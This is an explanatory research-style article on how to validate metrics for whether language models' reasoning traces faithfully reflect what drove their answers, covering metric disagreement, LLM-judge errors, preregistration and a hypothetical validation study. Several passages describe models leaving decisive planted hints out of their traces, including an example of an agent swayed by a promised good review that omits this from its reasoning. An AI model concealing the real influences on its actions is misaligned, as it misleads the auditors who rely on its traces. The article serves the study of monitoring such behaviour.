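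Validation studies of faithfulness metrics can avoid much of the problem by comparing traces instead of models. One model can produce thousands of traces, and researchers can measure each in many ways. Freiesleben makes a similar point about benchmarks, noting that it is easier to give dozens of long tests to the same model than to the same person. Traces that answer the same question are still related, so the analysis should resample by question. Results from one model also may not apply to other models.

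Another objection is that general ability drives almost every score, so two benchmarks can agree without measuring the same thing. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't account for this, and suggest removing the main shared dimension first. But if more capable models write less faithful traces, that could also remove some of the real variation in faithfulness. Reasoning tests agree no better with one another than with knowledge tests, which counts against the benchmarks. A high correlation between reasoning and knowledge isn't enough to discredit them by itself, because human abilities are also correlated and the leading theory of them includes a general factor.

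Low correlations can also be harmless. Doctors score newborn babies on five signs, including pulse and breathing, and add up the results. The total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. Desai and colleagues think some safety concepts may be similar. Researchers can explain low correlations this way only if they say in advance that their construct has several parts and measure each part separately.

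The most serious objection is that the same score may mean different things in different models. A question that tests reasoning in one model may test memory in another that saw the answer during training. Freiesleben would still start from theories of human ability, because people will interpret words like "reasoning" in the human sense, and would revise those theories where models differ. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to carry over whole theories from people, because models' abilities, unlike people's, grow predictably with the number of parameters. Faithfulness has no established human theory to borrow, so this dispute matters less there than the practical problem that XGLM illustrates. One model could score 0.1 on step removal because it ignored its reasoning, and another because it could easily redo the removed steps. Before ranking models by such a score, researchers would have to check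 within each model what makes the score rise and fall.

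## What follows when faithfulness metrics disagree?

One faithfulness metric can rate an explanation faithful while another rates it unfaithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) applied two such metrics to explanations that four language models had written for answers to six sets of questions. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations, averaged across the four models.

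One metric, called the *flip test* here, has the model edit its explanation to support a different answer, then asks the model the question again with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation passes if the model switches to the new answer. The other metric, called the *composite* here, averages three scores: how many questions about the explanation the model rates as answerable from the text, whether a rewritten explanation changes the answer, and whether the model detects missing information when key words are blanked out. An explanation passes if its average is at or above the 75th percentile for its dataset.

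| Questions | Disagreement | Only the composite accepts | Only the flip test accepts | Model that reverses the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 48% | 104 | 46 | – |
| Textual inference (e-SNLI) | 46% | 48 | 29 | – |
| Sarcasm (SNARKS) | 51% | 42 | 50 | Mistral-7B |
| Boolean logic | 53% | 65 | 67 | Llama-70B |
| Causal judgement | 53% | 32 | 70 | Mistral-7B |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 52% | 119 | 10 | – |

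The counts are averages over the four models. They don't show how many explanations both metrics accepted and how many both rejected, but kappa for the ECQA averages can't be above 0.07 whatever the split. The metrics therefore agree hardly more often than they would by chance.

Dhaini and colleagues describe the direction of disagreement as consistent across models within each dataset, but this holds for only three of the six datasets. On the sarcasm questions, the flip test is more lenient than the composite for three models. For Mistral-7B, however, the composite accepts 83 explanations that the flip test rejects, while the flip test accepts 5 that the composite rejects.

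Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off. It was meant to select the top quarter of explanations, but on GSM8K the composite accepted at least 119 of 250 on average, or 48%. Many explanations must have tied at the cut-off, and a slightly higher cut-off would have rejected all the tied ones.

The choice of metric also affected accuracy when explanations were used as examples. For each metric, Dhaini and colleagues put the six highest-scoring explanations into a prompt as worked examples. Mistral-7B solved 43% of the GSM8K problems with the examples selected using the composite metric and 8% with those selected using the flip test. This doesn't show that the composite measures faithfulness better, because an explanation can be a helpful example without being faithful. The examples also came from questions the model had originally got wrong, and their explanations had been regenerated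 to support the right answer.

### One of the metrics may be wrong

If every explanation is either faithful or unfaithful, then one metric is wrong each time the two disagree. Their error rates must add up to at least the disagreement rate, so on ECQA at least one metric mislabels 24% or more of the explanations. This doesn't show which metric that is, and both error rates could be much higher, since the metrics may also mislabel the same explanations.

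To find out which metric is at fault, researchers need sets of explanations whose correct ranking is known. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, made such sets for an older kind of explanation, which scores the importance of each input feature to a classifier. They used a simple model whose correct importance scores they could calculate, and shuffled a growing share of the explanations so that these no longer matched their examples. A valid metric should give steadily worse scores as more explanations are shuffled.

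Only one of the three metrics tested responded steadily as more explanations were shuffled. It removes inputs in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance falls. A second metric, based on how similar an explanation is to the other candidates, hardly responded until half of the explanations had been shuffled. Its more basic fault is that if most of the candidates are bad, it will probably give a bad one a high score. The third metric, which disturbs the most important inputs and measures the change in the output, neither rose nor fell steadily.

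Barr and colleagues also compared the three metrics on real tabular datasets, including one for spam detection, and found little agreement. The third metric's rankings depended on how many inputs the researchers disturbed. In one test on the spam data, they compared versions of an explanation method that differed only in their reference values. One version ranked first when they disturbed up to 11 inputs, another from 12 to 41, and a third above 41. With one type of disturbance, random numbers ranked above a real explanation.

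### The metrics may measure different things

Filler tokens and FUR could disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Filler tokens tests whether a model's answer depends on the written trace, while FUR tests whether it depends on knowledge in the weights that matches a step of the trace. A model could need the text of a calculation without having stored the result in its weights, in which case it would pass the filler tokens test and fail FUR.

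If two metrics disagree because they measure different properties, researchers should stop calling both properties faithfulness and validate each metric separately. But disagreement alone doesn't show that the properties differ, since two bad measures of the same property would also disagree. Each metric would also have to agree with other measures of the property it is meant to capture, which is Campbell and Fiske's requirement of convergent validity.

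This reading fits Dhaini and colleagues' pair less well, because a third of the composite is almost the same as the flip test. Both have the model rewrite its explanation to support another answer, then check whether the model's answer changes. Comparing that third directly with the flip test would help explain the disagreement. If they also disagreed on half of the explanations, the likely cause would be unstable measurement.

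### Faithfulness may leave choices open

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that both metrics can be sound and still disagree about one construct. On their account, faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but this leaves three choices open: what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. They write a faithfulness score for an explanation $e$ as

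$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

Here $\nu$ determines the comparisons $\omega$, such as versions of the input with some words deleted. The rule $\ell$ scores how much the model's response to each comparison supports the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines those scores, for example by averaging them.

Two common metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, fit this scheme easily. Both apply to explanations that pick out the important parts of an input.

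| Choice | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation claims | These parts are enough to support the output | The output depends on these parts |
| Comparison | The input with only these parts | The input without these parts |
| Score for the comparison | Higher if the output's probability stays high | Higher if the output's probability falls |
| Combination | None needed, as there is one comparison | None needed, as there is one comparison |

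Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four input features for which the two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Rescaled to probabilities, the model gives its output a probability of 1 when it has all four features:

| Features picked out | Probability with only these | Probability without these |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Features 2 and 3 rank higher on sufficiency because they support the output slightly better by themselves (0.35 against 0.30). Features 3 and 4 rank higher on comprehensiveness because the probability falls much further without them. Every number here is exact, so better measurement wouldn't remove the disagreement. Someone has to decide whether the explanation claims that the features support the output by themselves or that the output depends on them.

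The purpose of an explanation can help settle a disagreement between metrics. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose them. Their method takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's, and divides it among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 evenly between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice divides responsibility sensibly but is a poor guide for an applicant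 who wants to be approved next time.

Shanklin and colleagues go further and argue that open choices explain the disagreements they study better than rival concepts of faithfulness or measurement errors do. Their scheme partly builds in this conclusion, because it admits only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes metrics that alter the model's weights, such as FUR, and the view that an explanation must describe the right internal mechanism. Someone who holds that view would reject Claude's story about carrying the 1 even if it predicted every sum. The scheme also covers only explanations that score or select parts of the input.

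Step removal counts a reasoning trace as faithful only if the answer *needs* each step. A reader may take the trace to mean only that the model *performed* each step. If the model multiplied two numbers and could easily do so again once that step is removed, it performed the step even though the answer doesn't need it. A similar ambiguity affected the classifiers that Young compared, which used different criteria for what counts as acknowledging a hint.

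### Must an explanation mention the hint?

The best-known dispute of this kind is about planted hints. Many researchers call a trace unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A trace has to compress a huge, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it will leave out some influences even if everything it includes is accurate.

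They tested the flagged traces with filler tokens and FUR. These are the results for hints attributed to a Stanford professor on OpenbookQA, a set of 500 science questions:

| Model | Switched to the hinted answer | Flagged for not mentioning the hint | Accepted by filler tokens | Accepted by FUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 292 | 233 | 34 of 233 (15%) | 25 of 191 (13%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 54 | 16 of 54 (30%) | 32 of 34 (94%) |
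| Llama-3-8B | 179 | 175 | 7 of 24 (29%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 120 | 15 of 120 (13%) | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | 84 | 55 | 31 of 55 (56%) | – |

The share varies widely. Elsewhere in the study, 72% of Qwen's flagged traces passed the filler-tokens test for one type of hint, but only 1 of 471 from Llama-3.3-70B did for another. Some of the high figures also rest on few cases. Many of Llama-3-8B's traces were empty or degenerate after the hint, and FUR applies only where the model gives the same answer without a trace, so the 87% is based on only 15 of the 175 flagged traces.

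Passing these metrics also doesn't show that a trace is honest. If replacing the trace with dots changes the answer, the text helped produce the answer, but a convincing excuse can also help produce an answer, as the inverted step-removal scores suggest. Zaman and Srivastava have good evidence that many of these traces influenced the answers, but weaker evidence that they were faithful.

### Asking the model many times

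Their other main evidence is a new metric, *faithful@k*, which estimates the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. They generated 128 traces per question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If there are $n$ of these and $c$ mention the hint, the score for the question is

$$\text{faithful@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With professor hints, Gemma's score came close to 0.9 at $k=16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. The small models' scores barely rose when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a truly unfaithful model wouldn't mention the hint however many times they asked, so where scores do rise, they take the rise as evidence of incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness.

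The rise is much weaker evidence than it looks, because faithful@k cannot fall as $k$ increases. Suppose a model mentions the hint at random in 10 of 100 traces. Its score is 0.10 for one trace and 0.84 for 16. If it mentions another type of hint in one of 500 traces, its score for 16 traces is only about 0.03. Zaman and Srivastava take the contrast between steep and nearly flat curves for different hint types as evidence against such random mentions, but different base rates alone could produce it.

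Mistakes by the LLM judge could also inflate the score. In the check against human labels, the judge reported a mention in 11% of the traces that didn't credit the hint. If these errors were independent across traces, a model that never credited the hint would score about 0.85 at $k=16$. The flat curves show that the judge's error rate can't be that high for metadata and black squares. It could be higher for professor hints, where a trace can name the professor without giving the hint as a reason.

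In the abstract of their July 2026 ACL paper, Zaman and Srivastava attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight token limits. But faithful@k gives the model more attempts without raising the token limit on each one. It shows that a model can mention the hint but, as Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge, not whether a particular trace that omits the hint is incomplete or misleading. Someone monitoring a model usually has only the trace that led to its action.

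### When the missing reason is the important one

An AI agent might recommend a supplier after reading an email that promises it a good review in return. Its trace could accurately compare prices and delivery times, and those comparisons could affect its choice, but the trace might leave out the email. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, this trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, but an auditor would be looking for the part it leaves out.

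This is the strongest answer to their argument. Every explanation leaves things out, but a hint that changed the answer isn't a minor detail of the computation. Some of their own examples show the problem. In one, the model reached the hinted answer by stretching "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be kept clear. That reinterpretation may have led to the answer, but the explanation would mislead a reader about why the model made it.

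Training can produce the same kind of silence. In an experiment from *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a model learned arithmetic with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made the model mention the hints substantially more often. They also made its answers depend more on the hint as it appeared in the written reasoning, so the mentions weren't merely cosmetic. The earlier silence therefore can't have been an unavoidable result of compression.

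That paper calls the silence a failure of completeness, and *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) counts incompleteness as a type of unfaithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) instead describes work that separates faithfulness from *monitorability* and finds that models can seem faithful but be hard to monitor because they omit key factors. Which term is used matters less than stating which property a score measures. Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about a hint doesn't prove the stated steps are false. They also accept that hint tests are useful for measuring whether a model reports a known influence. That may be the more important property for safety monitoring.

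A changed answer doesn't always prove that the hint was decisive, though. Another of their datasets, StrategyQA, has yes-or-no questions, so a model that changes its answer for any reason ends up with the hinted one. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often the model changes its answer without being given a hint.

### What disagreement can show about validity

Disagreement limits how good two metrics can both be, provided they are meant to measure the same thing. If their scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they can't both have a correlation with the true value above

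$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

For two uncorrelated metrics, the limit is 0.71, so both could be fairly good measures of faithfulness, each responding to a different part of it. At a correlation of −0.5, the limit falls to 0.5, so at least one metric must be mediocre or worse. The formula sets no lower limit on validity, so both metrics could be useless even if they are highly correlated.

Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as measurement uncertainty and reporting it, which is good advice when the metrics test the same claim. But if one metric tests whether the answer needed the written steps and the other tests whether the model disclosed a hint, a range from 20% to 90% "faithful" doesn't describe uncertainty about any single quantity. Averaging the two would be worse, since a model could raise its average by relying more on its written steps while disclosing less.

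Researchers can separate these cases by fixing the claim, the comparisons and the rule for combining them before they compare metrics. If two procedures still disagree, at least one of them is measuring badly. If the disagreement disappears, it came from differences in those choices, and researchers still need to test whether the metrics are valid for either claim.

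## How can a metric be validated when every standard is a proxy?

If researchers have only two imperfect measures of faithfulness, the correlation between them can't show how good either one is. With three, they can estimate the validity of each without any correct labels, as long as the measures' errors are unrelated.

### Three proxies and no ground truth

Suppose researchers score the same traces with an activation-based metric (1), an LLM judge (2) and a perturbation test (3). Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be their correlations with true faithfulness. If their errors are independent, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with the truth, so $r_{12}=a_1a_2$, $r_{13}=a_1a_3$ and $r_{23}=a_2a_3$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves $a_1^2$, which gives

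$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}.$$

If the three correlations are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, the metric's validity is √(0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30) = 0.7. The same calculation gives 0.6 for the judge and 0.5 for the perturbation test.

Nutrition researchers call this the *method of triads*. They don't know exactly what people eat, so they compare a questionnaire with a food diary or interview and a marker in blood or urine. The resulting validity estimates can be very imprecise. *Use of the Method of Triads* (Pereira, Cade and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the sodium intake of 246 Brazilians and estimated the questionnaire's validity at 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 1.00. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, the estimate for vitamin B12 was 1.10, which is impossible for a correlation. *Systematic review of statistical approaches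 to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* (Bennett, Landry and colleagues, 2017) attributes such results to chance or, more often, to errors that aren't independent.

### Why agreement can't fix the direction

The formula gives the size of each validity but not its sign. Validities of −0.7, −0.6 and −0.5 produce the same correlations as 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, because the minus signs cancel in each product. Three metrics that all rank traces backwards can therefore agree with one another as well as three good ones. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proves a similar result for yes-or-no classifiers with independent errors, where the equations for their accuracies have two solutions and only one is correct.

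*Fast and Three-rious* (2020), which uses triplets of noisy labelling rules to train models, notes that knowing one sign is enough to work out the rest. Its main algorithm instead assumes that the rules are better than chance on average. That assumption would be risky for faithfulness metrics, since two related ones, step removal and prefix instability, were inverted on FaithCoT-Bench. Suppose their validities were −0.7 and −0.6 and a judge's was 0.5. Given the choice between (−0.7, −0.6, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.6, −0.5), the algorithm would select the second because its sum is positive, and so wrongly identify the judge as the inverted metric.

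Researchers therefore need at least one *directional anchor*, a set of cases where they know which explanations should score higher because of how they made the cases. They don't need to know how much higher.

### When the proxies share an error

Now suppose all three measures also respond to whether the answer is correct, each with a correlation of 0.5. If correctness is unrelated to faithfulness, this adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to every correlation, and they become 0.67, 0.60 and 0.55. The last column shows what happens if only the metric and the judge respond to correctness:

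| | True validity | Estimate if all three share the error | Estimate if only the first two do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-based metric | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| LLM judge | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Perturbation test | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

When two measures share an error, the third looks less valid than it is. If none of the three measured faithfulness, their shared response to correctness would still give each an estimated validity of 0.5. Bennett and colleagues report that when a questionnaire and an interview probably share errors, some researchers cautiously treat the triad estimate as an upper limit on the questionnaire's validity and the questionnaire's correlation with the biological marker as a lower limit. In the last column, these limits would put the metric's validity between 0.35 and 0.88.

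LLM judges share many errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, were wrong about the same pairs of replies. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they provide about as much information as $n/(1+(n-1)\bar\rho)$ independent judges. The ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier judges from different companies were more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

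Two proxies can also share an error because one is partly built from the other. Bhatia and colleagues support their faithfulness metric partly with a correlation of 0.89 between their method's explanations and the model's own chain of thought. But the metric already includes similarity to the chain of thought as a component, and the chain of thought may itself be unfaithful.

### Fixing the claim in advance

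A hypothetical study shows how a team could validate a new metric under these conditions. While a model answers, a readout searches its activations for each intermediate result stated in the trace, such as the 0.072 in the television problem. The score is the share of stated results the readout finds.

The team first writes down its claim that a higher score should mean the model relied on the steps in its trace. The claim doesn't cover whether the trace mentions every influence on the answer. The team also decides in advance that an AUROC whose 95% interval is entirely below 0.60 will count against the claim. Otherwise, a team that got an AUROC of 0.35 could decide afterwards that its score had measured unfaithfulness.

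*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for preregistration plans. Researchers register the exact model versions, the full prompts, the rules for excluding responses, the main outcome and any LLM judge's prompt. They also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot work. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a later estimate. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher free to choose among the versions could have reported a strong effect in either direction.

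Few evaluations work this way. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, and finds that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse a result. *Lie to Me*, which measured the faithfulness of 12 models, states that it was not preregistered. Chen and colleagues are an exception. They promised to treat their main finding, that judges notice broader claims more readily than more confident ones, as refuted if the difference was below 0.10, and they measured a difference of 0.12.

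### Standards that fail for different reasons

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* recommends comparing methods whose biases are unrelated and, ideally, push the result in opposite directions. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should choose the methods together before they start. For example, a team validating a faithfulness score could choose expert labels and planted cases. Expert labels could make the score look worse than it is, because experts may approve a smooth rationalisation that the score correctly marks down. Planted cases could make it look better than it is, because training a behaviour into a model may leave extra cues in the model's activations.

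To plant cases, the team trains copies of three open models to choose whichever option has a star beside it, while still writing ordinary reasoning. Without a star, they answer normally. For each question the team collects one trace with a star beside the correct option and one without a star, and keeps the pair only if both answers are correct and two checks succeed:

- With the starred trace held fixed, moving the star to another option changes the answer, even though the trace still argues for the old one.
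- Changing a number in the unstarred trace changes the answer to the one the new number implies.

The team keeps 150 pairs, 50 from each model. The unstarred trace in each pair should score higher, so these pairs are the directional anchor. An anchor like this would expose a score that ranks the traces in its pairs backwards.

Step removal would probably pass the second check, though, because that check selects traces whose answers need their steps and leaves out the easily re-derived answers that caused the inversion on FaithCoT-Bench. The expert labels include those cases, which is one reason to use both standards.

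A panel of LLM judges would add little here because they read the same text as the experts, while activations can hold different information. On Llama's wrong answers, Angdembay and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between their judge's scores and a probe's, and combining the two did slightly better than the judge alone.

### Negative controls

Before using any expert labels, the team runs the score on a copy of each network with random weights. The readout finds 58% of the stated results in the random copies, compared with 64% in the trained networks. It is mostly detecting that a number appeared earlier in the text.

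The plan's rule for this outcome was to subtract the random network's score from the trained network's for every trace. Vaccaro's template allows such changes if researchers write the rule in advance. The team then repeats the whole analysis on its pilot data with shuffled labels, to check that the analysis doesn't produce good results when the labels are unrelated to the data.

### How many traces?

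With $n$ faithful and $n$ unfaithful traces, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about $\sqrt{1/(6n)}$. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the difference the team hopes to detect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. To distinguish 0.60 from 0.50, it needs

$$n=\frac{2.80^2}{6\times 0.10^2}\approx 131$$

of each kind, or 262 in all.

Unequal groups need more traces. If a share $p$ of the traces is unfaithful, the total needed is $2.80^2/(12\,p(1-p)\times 0.10^2)$. At the rates in FaithCoT-Bench, this is about 560 traces with correct answers (14% unfaithful) and 265 with wrong answers (45% unfaithful). The approximation works fairly well on real data. It gives an interval of ±0.047 for the 633 traces in Angdembay and colleagues' step-removal test, and they found about ±0.042.

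Traces that share a question carry less information than independent ones. With three traces per question and a correlation of 0.25 between them, the team needs 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 times as many traces, or about 840 and 400. These numbers may be higher than necessary, since when Angdembay and colleagues resampled by question, the interval for their judge on wrong answers widened only from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726.

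The calculation guards against treating a small study's null result as evidence that a metric doesn't work. With 26 unfaithful and 137 faithful traces, the counts among Llama's correct answers, a metric with a true AUROC of 0.60 would reach significance only about a third of the time. Noisy labels and comparisons with a baseline both increase the number of traces needed. Detecting an AUROC lead of 0.05 over a baseline takes about 520 faithful and 520 unfaithful traces if the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5.

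### Baselines and subgroups

Two experts label the 1,240 traces. The team compares its score with simple alternatives, and resamples whole questions to get the intervals:

| | All traces | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 0.65 | 0.64 (0.57–0.71) | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) |
| Answer key | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Trace length | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Classifier trained on the text | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
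| Probe trained on the question alone | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Across all traces, the new score does worse than simply marking every wrong answer unfaithful. Among correct answers, where the answer key doesn't help, it beats the best baseline by 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16). Among wrong answers, its whole interval is below 0.60, so it fails the test the team set beforehand. Comparing the score with baselines and separating correct from wrong answers would show if it mainly detected mistakes, long traces or hard questions.

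The team also splits the correct answers by task and by model to check whether a good average hides a reversal. The AUROC is 0.69 on mathematics and 0.59 on logic, where the interval (0.49 to 0.69) includes the chance level of 0.5. Across the three models, it ranges from 0.61 to 0.67. The score ranks the right trace first in 72% of the planted pairs (64% to 79%).

### Held-out models

The team chose the readout's layer and settings on three models, so the score may depend on features specific to those models. To test this, the team plants 150 pairs in each of two models from other developers and applies the score unchanged. The right trace scores higher in 68% of pairs for one model (60% to 75%) and 49% for the other (41% to 57%).

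If the team used an LLM judge to label traces from the new models, it would also have to recheck the judge, whose error rates may differ on those traces. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's results only where the checked examples cover the new cases, and reporting a range otherwise.

### Stating the uses

These results suggest that an auditor could use the score only to decide which traces to read first, and only for correctly answered mathematics questions from the three original models. This use may extend to the first new model, but nobody has labelled its natural traces. The benefit would be modest. If the scores were normally distributed and 14% of traces were unfaithful, an AUROC of 0.64 would mean that the lowest-scoring fifth of traces contained about a third of the unfaithful ones.

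The results don't support certifying a single trace as faithful, ranking models, or using the score on wrong answers. They also don't support rewarding a model for a high score in training, since no one has tested whether the score keeps its meaning when models are trained to raise it. Naming the permitted uses prevents later readers from assuming that a "validated" score is valid in every setting.

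Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* takes a similar position on circuits. It rejects an overall score and expects most findings to earn only a partial verdict that names the kinds of evidence behind it, such as "causally suggestive".

### What to do with mixed results

In real studies, a metric often passes some tests and fails others. The pattern can help show whether the metric, the standard or the claim is at fault.

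| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes on judge labels, fails on planted cases | The metric and the judge both reward clear writing or correct answers, or the planting failed | Confirm the planting, then rewrite traces in another style without changing their steps. Until then, claim only agreement with the judge |
| Passes on planted cases, fails on expert labels | The planted cases contain unusual cues, or the experts miss what the text doesn't show | Intervene on a random sample of the annotated traces. Claim validity only for the planted type |
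| Right direction on planted cases, reversed on expert labels | The planted cases leave out a common kind of faithful trace | Add that kind to the anchor and narrow the claim |
| Reversed on every standard | The argument for the metric's direction is wrong | Register the opposite sign as a new hypothesis and test it on new traces |
| Passes overall, fails within correct and wrong answers | The metric detects mistakes | Don't call it a faithfulness metric |
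| Passes the main tests, but scores as well on random networks | The metric responds to the text or the analysis | Redesign it |
| Passes on the original models, fails on a new one | The metric depends on features of those models | Limit its use to models that have passed |
| The interval includes both 0.50 and 0.60 | The study is too small | Collect more traces before drawing a conclusion |

The first pattern deserves the most suspicion, because judge labels are the easiest standard to obtain and many studies use no other. Failure on planted cases doesn't by itself prove that a metric is invalid, though. If moving the star had changed only half of the answers, for example, many of the planted labels would have been wrong.

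### Checklists and costs

Published checklists cover parts of this procedure. The eight-part checklist in *Measuring what Matters* includes a precise definition of the construct, control of unrelated abilities, and uncertainty estimates. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to state how they obtained each label, report how well surface features alone predict the labels, and test judges with relevant and irrelevant edits. Neither checklist requires a case whose correct order is known by construction.

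Checklists also have a poor record of adoption. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) argues that filling in forms by hand duplicates work, and its system instead collects published information automatically, covering more than 100,000 reported results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Automatic collection can't recover predictions that nobody wrote down, so researchers still have to preregister them separately.

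*Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have used it generally recommend it. Vaccaro argues that low costs strengthen the case for a registered plan because they make it easier to try hundreds of versions of an experiment and report one. This answers the objection that a plan is pointless when an AI experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

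Expert labels are probably the largest expense. If each of the two experts spends ten minutes on a trace, the invented study needs more than 400 hours of their time. Chen and colleagues left one planned comparison undone because it required another round of annotation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that researchers who use human labels to calibrate a judge must also find out how often the humans are wrong, which adds to the expense. Statistics that need no labels would save money, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that they can't answer questions about the judge itself. Those questions need trusted labels or tests with varied wording.

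Computing can cost much less. Angdembay and colleagues ran their experiments on two consumer graphics cards with 8 GB of memory each. But their open models were small, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that the methods that show activations in the most detail often scale poorly.

Researchers can limit the expense of validation by starting with inexpensive tests that use random networks, shuffled labels and simple baselines. They can also try a new metric on FaithCoT-Bench's existing labels before commissioning their own. In the invented study, tests on random networks revealed a serious fault before the experts had labelled any traces.
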